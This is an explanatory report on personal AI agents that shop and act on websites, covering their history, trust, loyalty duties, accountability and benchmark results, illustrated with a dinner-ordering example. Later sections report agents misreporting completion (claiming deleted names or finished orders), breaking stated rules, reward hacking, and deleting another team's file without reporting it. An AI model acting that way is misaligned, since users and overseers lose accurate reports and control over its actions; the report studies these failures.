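# Trust and Accountability for Personal Agents That Act on the Web

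## What is a user-side agent, and how does it act on the Web?

A user-side agent is software that acts on websites for a person, with some freedom to choose the steps. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as "order the ingredients for this recipe", and the agent opens pages, fills in forms with the user's details and, if the user allows it, pays. OpenAI and Google both offer such agents to the public. These agents handle a person's data, money and accounts, often while the person is doing something else. This raises questions of trust (when should a person rely on an agent?) and accountability (who must explain and correct its mistakes?).

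The agents of 2026 run on a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions and interpret images. The freedom in the definition comes from the model, because nobody specifies in advance which button it should press on a given page.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the Web, uses the similar term "user agent" more broadly. W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note by its Technical Architecture Group, applies the term to any software that interacts with outside websites on its user's behalf, which includes ordinary browsers and search engines as well as AI systems. An ordinary browser leaves the user to choose the steps. It may fill a stored address into a form, but an agent could also pick the home or work address depending on the purchase, as Bonatti, Domingue and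 colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents*. Fixed automation scripts only replay steps that a programmer wrote for one interface, so they tend to break when a site moves a button, and they are no use on a site the programmer never saw.

A supermarket's own chatbot is harder to distinguish from a user-side agent, since it may look the same to a customer and even run on the same model. The two differ in whom they work for. The chatbot belongs to the supermarket and deals with the supermarket's own content, while the agent used by Sam, our example user from here on, visits the supermarket as an outsider on Sam's behalf and can go to a competitor next. Where the software runs doesn't determine whose side it is on. *How would AI Agents change the Web platform?* (Hazaël-Massieux, 2025) sketches two user-side agents, one that operates a browser across several sites and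 another that works mostly on a remote server, with the user's browser only passing it directions.

### The loop

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the basic cycle as repeated perception, reasoning and action. Suppose Sam wants green bell peppers from a supermarket's site. The agent takes a screenshot of the page and adds it to the model's input, alongside Sam's request and the earlier screenshots and actions. The model writes out intermediate reasoning and then an action, such as clicking the search box and typing "green bell pepper". The browser carries this out with a virtual mouse and keyboard. The agent then adds another screenshot to the input, which shows that the peppers are out of stock. The model might respond by searching for yellow peppers or asking Sam a question.

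The cycle stops when the model judges the task complete or needs something from its user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent may confirm a task as done when it is not, or put the wrong quantity in a basket.

An agent can sometimes use an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program accepts from another, instead of working through the screen. A shop with an API can take "add two yellow peppers" as a structured message and return a structured answer, so the model has no page to interpret. The e-commerce company Shopify took this approach in September 2026. Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, reports that Shopify's tools let an agent in the browser update a shopper's checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms. OpenAI supports similar tools, called "site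 tools". OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* notes that these may expose functions that the visible page lacks, which brings its own risks.

Bonatti and colleagues suggest a middle course in which an agent would inspect the forms in a page's code and the requests the page sends, then send such requests itself without looking at a picture of the page.

APIs remove a lot of guesswork for the model, but they exist only where a site's owner has built them. An agent can operate the screen almost anywhere a person can click, which is why OpenAI chose that method for its first agent. However, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a site may block the agent even when the site works normally in the user's own browser. Current products combine the two methods, and ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job directly.

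Some browser assistants go through only part of the loop. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes between retrieval and action in the two modes of OpenAI's Chrome extension. In Chat mode, the extension reads the open tabs and answers questions about them. In Work mode, it clicks, types and submits, typically on pages where the user has already signed in. An error in Work mode can therefore result in an order or a sent message, rather than just a bad answer as in Chat mode.

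### Sam's dinner

Bonatti and colleagues illustrate their proposal with the example of a dinner. Sam expects Jane at eight and wants to cook Thai food. He is pre-diabetic and she is allergic to shellfish. His agent checks his working hours and commute and proposes leaving out any recipe that takes more than an hour. It finds quick recipes without shellfish, then flags any that are likely to push his blood glucose above his doctor's limit of 180 mg/dL after a meal, or that have a glycaemic index (a measure of how fast a food raises blood glucose) above 70. Sam asks what Jane might like, so his agent sends the recipes to Jane's agent, which advises against several because she hates coriander. Sam is interested in a tofu green curry with a glycaemic index of 78, and his agent proposes replacing the jasmine rice with cauliflower rice. Sam refuses because it is a special occasion.

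He then has the agent order the ingredients from a local supermarket. Green peppers are out of stock, so Sam accepts yellow ones. The agent prepares a delivery to his home and asks him to confirm it. After dinner he has slight heartburn. The agent orders antacids and, at his request, records that green curry may disagree with him.

This report adds three rules of Sam's that are not in the original. The agent may spend up to 60 euros without asking, the grocer may learn of the allergy, and no shop may learn Sam's glucose readings.

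Data starts to move well before the agent reaches the shop. Sam's calendar and his doctor's limits go to his agent, which usually means to the servers of the company that runs it. His agent sends the candidate recipes to Jane's agent, and if it includes the glucose flags, they reveal Sam's condition. Jane's agent sends back her dislike of coriander. The supermarket receives an address, a basket and, under Sam's second rule, the allergy. The allergy is useful to the supermarket because many ready-made green curry pastes contain shrimp paste, and a careless substitution could hurt Jane. The antacid order also reveals something about Sam's health to a shop, which none of his three rules mentions.

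Only the two orders involve payment, and Sam's rules give the agent more freedom to pay without asking than current products usually do. OpenAI's cloud browser, which ChatGPT operates on a remote computer, requests confirmation before a payment. Google's agent may hand the final step of a transaction back to the user. Under Sam's 60-euro allowance, the agent could pay for a 45-euro basket without showing it to him first.

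Authority is harder to see than money. Sam gives the agent some with each request and takes some back when he refuses the cauliflower rice. He probably gives it the most when he signs in to a site. OpenAI keeps the password from the model by sending it directly from a secure form to the remote browser, but the session stays signed in for later tasks until it expires. A session on a grocery account typically gives the agent access to the order history, the saved addresses and perhaps a stored card, which is far more than it needs to shop for one curry.

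This order involves several parties. Sam is the user. The agent provider is the company or project that supplies the agent, and the model developer is whoever trained the language model inside it. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but the two can be different organizations. In January 2025, OpenAI announced plans to let outside developers build and supply their own agents using the model behind its browser agent. The website's owner writes the pages that the model reads and decides whether to admit agents. The order also involves third parties such as Jane. She has her own agent, but her allergy would be in Sam's records even if she had never used one, and she has not agreed to any of Sam's rules about who may learn of it.

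### From 2001 to late 2026

The idea of a user-side agent is much older than the technology. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) opens with a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs a specialist and a series of physical therapy sessions. Lucy's agent gets details of the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated providers within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and matches their free appointments to the siblings' diaries. Pete dislikes the result, a hospital across town, and sets his own agent to search again with stricter preferences. Lucy's agent passes along access certificates and the data it has already sorted. The new plan comes with a warning that the insurer's list omits the clinic as a physical therapy provider, and an assurance that the agent has verified the clinic's status by other means.

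A fairly simple agent was supposed to be enough for all this, because the people who ran websites would put the meaning into the pages. They would write it as short statements with a subject, verb and object, such as "Dr. Hartman works at this clinic", and use shared vocabularies to fix what each term meant. Agents would also send each other proofs of their answers and check digital signatures before accepting a claim. A large set of such linked statements is now called a knowledge graph, and Sam's could include "Jane is allergic to shellfish". Bonatti and colleagues propose connecting an agent like Sam's to a graph of the user's own data, under the user's control, and call the result a Computer-Using Personal Agent.

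Most websites did not annotate their pages for agents. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the effort annotation required and the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to agree on vocabularies. It also argues that the agents of the time were too limited to produce applications that would have made the effort worthwhile. Language models removed much of the need for annotation, because they can work out from an ordinary page written for people that Dr. Hartman works on Mondays.

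OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a preview for its highest-paying subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists grocery orders among the agent's uses and describes the user taking over to enter passwords and card details. In OpenAI's own trials, Operator put a shopping list into a to-do app in all ten attempts but completed a house search with several conditions in only three of ten.

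Products have come and gone quickly since. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025. In October it launched Atlas, a browser with an agent mode that was limited to paying subscribers, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). Perplexity's Comet and The Browser Company's Dia, which ITdaily's *OpenAI bids farewell to Atlas* names as rivals, took the same approach. Atlas lasted less than ten months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced its retirement in July 2026 and introduced its successor, ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours and run tasks on a schedule.

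The limits on these agents changed just as quickly. At launch, the cloud browser could not sign in to websites or make payments, according to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By the autumn, it could sign in, and OpenAI's instructions covered payments that the user confirms.

Google added its agent, auto browse, to Chrome in January 2026, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported. In May it launched Gemini Spark, an assistant that works in the background. Brown (2026), in *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*, describes a launch example close to Sam's case, in which Spark reminds a user to bring snacks to an event and recalls a nut allergy from the user's other Google apps. Since July, Spark has also been able to use the accounts a person has open in Chrome, with that person's permission,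 as Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*. If Sam pays in euros, Spark was probably unavailable to Sam. PPC Land's *Gemini Spark blocks EU and UK users as Google adds 160 countries* reported that Google had left out the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

How many people use these agents depends heavily on what one counts. ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding agent Codex together reportedly passed 10 million users within three weeks of Work's launch, according to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (2026), but Codex alone already had more than 5 million weekly users, most of them writing software. In shopping, Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% in a year. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) found that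 most shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Some of that gap may come from the products' design, since an order may not count as an agent's if a person makes the last click. Meta's Muse accounted for 53% of the orders that agents placed, according to figures from the fraud-prevention company Forter cited in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

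### Can an agent now do what Lucy's did?

Three days after Operator's release, a week-long research seminar opened at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. James Hendler, who co-wrote the 2001 article, gave a talk there. His summary of it appears in the seminar's report, *Trust and Accountability in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self Determination*, by Domingue, Ibáñez and colleagues. Hendler wrote that despite everything that had happened in AI and in agents, "we still cannot do the simple task" from the 2001 article.

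Most of the errand now looks feasible. An agent can take Lucy's request in plain language, search the sites of clinics and insurers, read the ratings and compare free appointments with a connected calendar. OpenAI's examples include a similar task, finding an appointment at a motor vehicle office and preparing the booking for approval. The clinic still has to take bookings online and admit agents, and Lucy has to sign in to the insurer's site and approve the result. She should also check it, because *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) still reported failures in September.

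In *Software Agents*, the illustration to the 2001 article, Lucy's agent negotiates a price with a provider-finding service, which then sends out its own agents. The doctor's agent releases medical information on request, and Pete's agent receives certificates that give it access to Lucy's data. By contrast, OpenAI's and Google's instructions describe an agent that works for one account holder on websites and connected apps. In April 2025, Google published Agent-to-Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers find and message one another. But the doctor's agent cannot tell from a message format whether the caller really acts for Lucy, or how much of her mother's record it may have. So Hendler's remark still holds for the scenario as written, though probably no longer for the appointment Lucy wanted. Similarly, an agent can order Sam's groceries today, but the exchange with Jane's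 agent would need arrangements that OpenAI's and Google's products do not yet offer.

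## What would it mean for such an agent to deserve trust?

Sam trusts his agent if he relies on it, for instance by letting it pay for a 45-euro basket he hasn't seen. Trust is the user's attitude, and trustworthiness is the set of properties in the agent that would justify it. Sam might trust an untrustworthy agent because it writes politely, or avoid a trustworthy one after hearing about a friend's ruined order.

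Trust is hard to define. *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination* (Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues, 2023) starts from a dictionary definition, "firm belief in the reliability, truth, or ability of someone or something". In a talk included in the seminar report by Domingue and colleagues, Aisling Third warned that different fields define trust differently, which could cause serious problems when systems built on different definitions interact. Third proposed modelling the factors behind a person's decision to trust, such as their values and need for secrecy, rather than trust itself.

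### Competence and loyalty

The dictionary definition mostly concerns competence. A competent agent finds the right curry paste, keeps the basket under 60 euros and detects a failed payment. But Sam also needs the agent to be loyal, meaning that its choices serve him even when its provider or a shop would gain from a different choice. A position paper, *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026), argues that "a more capable model is not a more benevolent model". If a company optimizes its model for revenue and keeping users, a more capable model will be better at bringing in revenue and keeping users. A competent but disloyal agent may be worse for Sam than a clumsy one, because he is less likely to notice when it acts against his interests.

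*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), uses Amazon's shopping agent as its main example. Since April 2025, Amazon's "Buy for Me" has bought products from other shops' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. This gives shoppers more choice, but it also gives Amazon data on what they buy from its competitors, and Amazon has an incentive to steer them towards its advertisers. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. This is evidence of a conflict of interest, but researchers have to measure separately whether the agent actually steers shoppers.

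The obvious remedy is to make companies disclose such conflicts. Genasci Smith and colleagues think this is useful but insufficient, because disclosure only helps people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and somewhere else to go. Sam also never sees the products that his agent passed over. They want the law to treat developers and deployers of agents as fiduciaries, meaning parties who must put someone else's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. These companies would have to:

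- disclose referral fees and similar arrangements;
- avoid steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- use the data only to carry out instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The brief proposes starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so Sam's grocery order might not be covered at first, even though it discloses an allergy.

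Similar proposals for digital platforms never became law. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, attributes this partly to platforms having no defined purpose and no meaningful delegation from their users. An agent with Sam's shopping list has a defined purpose and a meaningful delegation from Sam.

An agent can also fail its user without anyone having a motive. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, compares AI agents with human agents under American law. A human agent who serves the other side usually does so for money or convenience. A language model may do it because Sam's request and the shop's page reach it as text in the same input, and it cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. The result for Sam is much the same, but a rule against commissions wouldn't prevent this kind of failure.

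### Accountability

Suppose the supermarket delivers a curry paste that contains shrimp. Accountability starts with finding out whether the agent chose the paste, the supermarket substituted it, or Sam's data didn't include Jane's allergy. The responsible party should then explain why it happened and provide redress, which might be a refund, a correction to the software or, if Jane had eaten the curry, compensation.

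Some of this can exist without the rest. A shop may refund Sam without asking questions, which leaves the fault in place for the next order. Or the agent may keep a perfect log that Sam can't take to anyone.

Ibáñez and colleagues describe the main barrier as the "problem of many hands," in which so many people and companies contribute to an AI service that it is hard to say who is responsible for a harm. As a technical remedy, they propose better provenance for both the facts in a knowledge graph and the process that produced the model. They divide explanation similarly. For Sam, one part would explain why "Jane is allergic to shellfish" is in his graph, and the other would explain how the model used that fact when it chose the paste.

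Sam can't recover the cost of the paste through provenance alone, though. He needs a person or company that must answer his complaint because, as Cheong and colleagues point out, the agent has no assets or reputation to lose. The law on who that should be is unsettled.

### What do the others need?

The supermarket needs to know that the order is genuine, but it doesn't need Sam's agent to be loyal to it. Genasci Smith and colleagues say a business should be able to verify who the user is, who deploys and controls the agent, and what the user has authorized. Today an agent typically signs in with its user's credentials, so the supermarket can't tell the agent from Sam and can't refuse a request that goes beyond what Sam allowed.

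Jane needs the agent to get her allergy right and to tell no more people than necessary. Her position is weak because she can't change its settings or switch to another provider. W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which someone who uploads their contacts to a website may be more willing to reveal these relationships than the contacts are. W3C concedes that such cases may have no simple solution.

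These needs can conflict. The more the supermarket can verify about an order, the more it learns about Sam. If the agent kept the allergy completely secret, Jane would have more privacy, but dinner would be more dangerous for her.

### Three duties

The W3C note *User Agents*, published on 22 October 2026, says that a user agent owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. Most of the note's examples involve browsers.

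Protection covers the user's device and data. A page should not be able to change Sam's computer just because he or his agent visits it. The data a site receives should match his preferences and be kept to a minimum. His address meets both conditions, and so does his allergy, which Sam allows the agent to share and the supermarket can use. A glucose reading would meet neither condition. The antacids are less clear, because the supermarket has to know what it is delivering but Sam's rules don't cover them.

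W3C's examples of threats include malicious code, tracking and pages that try to read local files. Sam's agent also reads pages for him, so a misleading sentence can do damage without any code. W3C expects user agents to help their users avoid deception, which is difficult when the page misleads the agent itself.

Honesty requires the agent to tell the user what it does for them and what the consequences are. The final note added that where users can't readily observe the work, they should get "meaningful visibility" into the sources, actions and outcomes, which matters especially for AI agents. Sam's agent does well when it reports that green peppers are out of stock and asks about yellow ones. If it pays under his 60-euro allowance, it should at least report afterwards what it bought, where and for how much. Because W3C asks for more than not lying, the agent would fail if it reported a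 completed order after the checkout had timed out, even if nobody designed it to mislead.

This is a lot to ask of current models. Cheong and colleagues cite an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names, when it had removed them from a memory file but not from the text of the session. W3C also wants explanations to come at a useful moment, and Sam probably doesn't want several messages about coconut milk while he is cooking.

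A loyal agent puts the user's interests above everyone else's, including those of the company that makes the software. If the provider earns a commission from one supermarket, the agent may still order there when that is best for Sam, but not because of the commission. W3C accepts that a user agent can collect payment, and holds that its loyalty remains with the user whoever pays, even if the user accepted the arrangement passively. W3C's August draft, *Web User Agents* (2026), was stricter and accepted payment only if it was fair and agreed in advance. Dropping those conditions looks like a mistake, because Sam is least able to watch for a commission he never agreed to.

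A loyal agent also lets its user switch to a competitor. Sam should be able to transfer his history and passwords, and presumably the agent's records about him, such as the note that green curry may disagree with him.

### Commitments and copy protection

An agent can be loyal and still hold its user to a bargain. W3C defines a "credible commitment" as a deliberate restriction on the user's future options that a page requires before it provides a service. The restriction may cover only the use of that service, and the user must still be able to abandon the service and clear their data without further consequences. Suppose the supermarket offers free delivery if Sam can't change the basket after noon. His agent could accept this and later refuse to help him change it. A discount in return for his order history at other shops would not qualify, because it involves more than his use of the supermarket's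 service. The requirement that users can leave without further consequences fits shopping less well, since cancelling an order often costs money.

The note's example is copy protection. Around 2012, browser makers and W3C worried that copyright owners would let people play films only outside the Web, on systems that made copying difficult. Viewers couldn't credibly promise not to copy a film, because nothing prevents someone from copying an ordinary file. After what W3C describes as effectively collective bargaining, browsers adopted Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a system for playing protected media. A browser with EME plays the film but won't help its user copy it. W3C defends this on the grounds that the restriction applies only to media the user chose to play, and that the user might not have received the film otherwise.

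W3C acknowledges that many people consider EME a mistake, but argues that a bad bargain breaches the duty of loyalty only if the user agent wasn't putting its users first. This test depends on motives, which outsiders can rarely check, and W3C took part in the bargain it is judging. For an agent that makes small bargains with shops every week, it would be more practical to judge loyalty by results, such as whether Sam paid more than he would have elsewhere for the same basket.

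### Does the note bind anyone?

The note states that Group Notes are "not endorsed by W3C nor its Members", and that its duties are meant to take effect through the standards that user agents implement. Its wording also softened between the August draft and the final version in October, from saying that a user agent "must serve" its user's interests to saying that it "serves" them.

The duties have more support than the note does. The *Privacy Principles* of May 2025 already included all three, along with a duty of discretion in disclosing personal data. That document isn't a formal standard either, but it is a W3C Statement, so W3C and its members endorsed it after extensive consensus-building. It is stricter in places, since it counts processing that potentially conflicts with the user's interest as disloyal even if the user also benefits. The Technical Architecture Group reviews every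 specification produced at W3C, as Lafon explains, so it can raise these duties when someone proposes a new browser feature. It has much less influence over which supermarket an agent picks, because no web specification covers that.

Legislation could go further. US senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would prohibit an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment, require it to act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", and give users access to real-time records of its actions. Under the June draft, no contract or consent could waive these duties, and users could complain to the Federal Trade Commission. The bill is not yet binding either. Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to a Senate committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

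### Who should control the agent?

Duties may not achieve much if providers make money by neglecting them. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, therefore focus on control. They contrast "platform agents", which companies like Google, Amazon or Meta control and design for their own benefit, with "agent advocates", which users control and which act only for them. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

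1. Today's platforms are self-interested go-betweens. A lawyer represents one side, whereas a platform stands between buyers and sellers, takes a cut and largely determines how they can deal with each other.
2. Agents will eventually handle most of what people do online.
3. By default, platform companies will control these agents, because they already have the users, the data and the investment. Many of their challengers want to become platforms too.
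4. Platform agents would make existing harms worse. Targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns and rarely sways a given individual, but an agent that knows a user like a close friend could manipulate that user much more precisely. People would also compare fewer products themselves and find it harder to leave.
5. If each side had its own representative, neither would be at the mercy of a self-interested go-between.
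6. Agent advocates are feasible with public support: access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out.

So researchers, developers and governments should promote agent advocates.

The forecast that agents will take over is the least certain part for shopping, because agents still place very few orders. The prediction about control looks better so far, because Meta's agent placed about half of those orders in Forter's figures.

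Kapoor and colleagues also present the case for platform-run agents. Platform companies have more data, computing power and engineers, as well as established security practices, so their agents will probably be more convenient. Hundreds of millions of people already use platform-run chatbots although alternatives exist. Shops and news sites may limit the harm by blocking platform agents or negotiating terms with them. A company that builds advocates also has to make money, and might later turn them into platform agents. No one yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal.

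They reply that there is a spectrum between the two types and that moving towards advocates is worthwhile even if nobody gets all the way. This seems right. But they call advocates a "pareto improvement" on the default path, meaning that some people would be better off and nobody worse off. This is too strong, since they also write that a decentralized economy of agents would be riskier. If a small company's advocate leaked Sam's card details, he might well have been better off with Google.

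User control also has limits. Sam could run an agent on his own laptop and keep his data there, but somebody else would still have trained the model. Cheong and colleagues note that training shapes the agent's reasoning from the inside. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, several leading downloadable models came from platform companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba.

### When should an agent not do what its user wants?

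Under American agency law, as Cheong and colleagues describe it, a human agent who carries out an unlawful instruction breaches a duty, and one who declines must tell the person who gave it. So if Sam asked for medicine with a forged prescription, his personal agent should refuse and tell him so, rather than claim that the pharmacy's site is down. Someone other than Sam must therefore be able to set limits on the agent. But a provider could use this power to protect its own business, for example by calling a competitor's shop unsafe. Publishing the grounds for refusal would help users tell legitimate refusals from self-serving ones.

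An agent can harm other people without breaking the law. Suppose Sam's agent reserves five delivery slots and cancels four at the last minute. Sam benefits at the expense of everyone else who wanted a delivery that evening. Taken literally, the W3C note would favour Sam, since it ranks his interests above those of any other party. But W3C's *Ethical Web Principles* says that the Web should not harm society and that designers should consider vulnerable people in particular. The two documents are compatible if loyalty means that the agent puts Sam ahead of those who want to profit from him, but does not entitle him to harm bystanders like Jane.

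The hardest cases involve only the user. Sam is pre-diabetic and wants jasmine rice. Should a loyal agent follow his stated preference or look after his health? Erickson (2026) argues that conversational agents should meet a standard of care like that of a lawyer or surgeon, which goes beyond alignment with the user's goals. The *Privacy Principles* also allow a user agent to sometimes protect people from themselves by blocking or slowing down a dangerous decision. But a provider could claim that almost any steering is for Sam's own good.

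Warner's draft bill has this problem. It would prohibit an agent from causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm or acting against the user's directions, and the user couldn't waive either rule. If the bill is read literally, buying the jasmine rice might break the first rule and buying cauliflower rice might break the second. A court would probably not count one sugary dinner as harm, but the draft doesn't state which rule takes priority in a more serious case.

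A better test is W3C's account of autonomy, under which a system improves people's autonomy if its shortcuts lead to decisions closer to those they would have made with unlimited time and intellectual ability. Sam knew about the glucose risk, heard the alternative and gave a reason for refusing it, so more reflection would probably not have changed his mind. His agent was right to warn him and then order the rice. If Sam had insisted on shrimp paste without telling Jane, warning him would not have been enough.

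## How well do today's agents serve their users?

Researchers have measured agents' competence much more often than their loyalty. They usually measure competence with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the results, and report the share of tasks an agent finishes. But an agent that finishes Sam's order may still have broken one of his rules, picked a poor product or paid too much.

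### Finishing the task

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, November 2026), one of the broadest tests, sets 300 tasks on 20 web applications that imitate familiar services such as Slack, Airbnb and Google Flights. An agent gets at most 50 browser actions per task and succeeds only if it meets every criterion that people wrote for that task. OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each running inside its developer's coding agent, tied for first with a success rate of 62.3%. Both did worse when a task involved more than one site. GPT 6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 67.2% to 52.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 65.7% to 55.2%. Sam's dinner involves a calendar, recipes and a shop, so the multi-site results are closer to his case.

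These rates probably understate how agents do on everyday errands, because Kerboua and colleagues excluded any task that a test agent solved on its first attempt. Agents scored higher in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (June 2026), where Anthropic's computer-use agent completed 82.8% of tasks on a shopping site and 86.1% on a food site, and OpenAI's completed 78.9% and 81.1%. Exploration was scored separately, and the two agents reached 98.9% and 95.6% on the shopping site, so they nearly always found what they were looking for and most of their failures came afterwards. *WebFovea* (2026) cites a similar finding from WebRetriever, a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, where success at navigating did not reliably predict whether the agent completed the task.

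How an agent connects to a site also affects its success rate and cost. The company nekuda ran 2,352 trials on eight sites in August. Its *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 97% of attempts when the site gave them direct tools, as Shopify's checkout now does. When they had to read screenshots or the page's code, they succeeded in 84% to 94% of attempts and cost 3 to 11 times as much.

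Some tests also give partial credit, so an agent could earn points for filling Sam's basket without paying for it. *CUAWright* (2026) lists average partial-credit scores of 68.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop tasks.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, it would complete about 61% of tasks that take 50 steps, the limit in WebArena-Pro. Halving the error rate would raise that to 78%. To complete 95% of these tasks, the agent would need to make no more than about one error per thousand steps.

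Independence here means that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, which isn't realistic. An agent that misreads a price per kilo as a price per item may get the next five steps wrong, and errors that cluster like this ruin fewer tasks than the same number of errors spread evenly. Agents can also recover, for example by going back when they notice the wrong peppers in the basket. Both effects make the calculation too pessimistic. But later steps may be harder, since the model's input fills up with old screenshots. I wouldn't use the formula to predict a success rate, but it explains why a tiny improvement per step can matter a lot over a long task.

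Repetition has a similar effect. Sam wants an agent that gets his weekly order right every week. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 passed 46% of 50 airline service tasks on all four attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 72%.

### Finishing within the rules

Suppose Sam's agent takes on ten orders and completes eight, but gives the shop his glucose readings in two of those eight. Its success rate is 80%, but Sam would be happy with only six of the orders, or 60%. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) calls this second figure "completion under policy", where a policy is a rule about what the agent may, must or must not do. It is the share of all tasks that the agent completes without breaking any rule. An agent scores low if it often breaks rules, and also if it avoids breaking them by doing nothing.

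The benchmark has 375 tasks in three business applications and 3,057 rules, such as asking the user before deleting a customer's record. Levy and colleagues tested three publicly available agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so nearly two in five completed tasks involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. These figures count a task as a success if any of three attempts worked. When the agents had to succeed on all three, the rate was 2% to 5%.

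An agent can have a small gap between the two rates without being careful. WebVoyager, one of the three, completed 12.8% of tasks and 10.3% under policy, and the gap was small mainly because it seldom got far enough for a rule to apply.

GPT-4o is now several generations old. In *SkillHarness* (June 2026), Chen, Yi and colleagues repeated the tests on two of the three applications with GPT-5.4-mini, a newer but small model. It completed 17.5% of the tasks, and 14.2% under policy. The effect of policy differed greatly between the applications. On GitLab, a tool for software developers, none of the completed tasks involved a violation, while on SuiteCRM, which stores customer records, the completion rate fell from 20.5% to 5.1% under policy. When the agent could reuse procedures it had learned earlier, with conditions for when they were safe, it completed 38.9% of tasks overall and 31.3% under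 policy. Chen and colleagues also trace some failures to conflicts between the benchmark's tasks and its own rules, so a perfect score may be impossible.

The results were different on *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark of office software from October. It includes 165 tasks on which something is forbidden. Across 16 model runs, 2,640 attempts in all, the agents broke no rule in 91.2% of attempts but fully succeeded in only 66.8%. In nearly three quarters of the failures, the agent stayed within the rules but left some required part undone. The two benchmarks are too different to compare directly, but if this result is typical, agents now fail more often by doing too little than by doing something forbidden. Sam would rather his agent leave out a tin of coconut milk than leak a glucose reading. Still, if it broke a rule as often as these agents did, it would do so on four or five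 of his weekly orders each year.

Some of these failures seem to depend on how the agent receives its rules rather than on the model's ability. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), adding a separate policy system raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 81% to 96% on one set of office tasks and from 50% to 68.5% on a harder set.

Completion under policy covers only written rules. *WebRider* (2026) gives the example of a person asking for a good refurbished camera under $900. The price limit is explicit, but a cautious buyer also expects the agent to check the seller's reputation, the warranty and the return policy. An agent can find a camera for $850 without checking any of these. In a study with human judges, *WebRider* found that success at the end of a task and the acceptability of individual steps "diverge significantly".

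### Cheating

Agents sometimes make a task look finished by taking a shortcut that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched a public record of its results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rates differ widely, even between the two Google models, so it matters a lot which model Sam's provider has chosen.

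It is hard to tell how closely the scenarios resemble Sam's errands, because Gray Swan describes them as "ordinary tasks" but keeps the details private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one public example, in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This is office work rather than shopping, but an agent could do something similar at home. If Sam asked his agent to make room for a delivery in a calendar he shares with Jane, it might delete one of her appointments and tell him that the evening was free.

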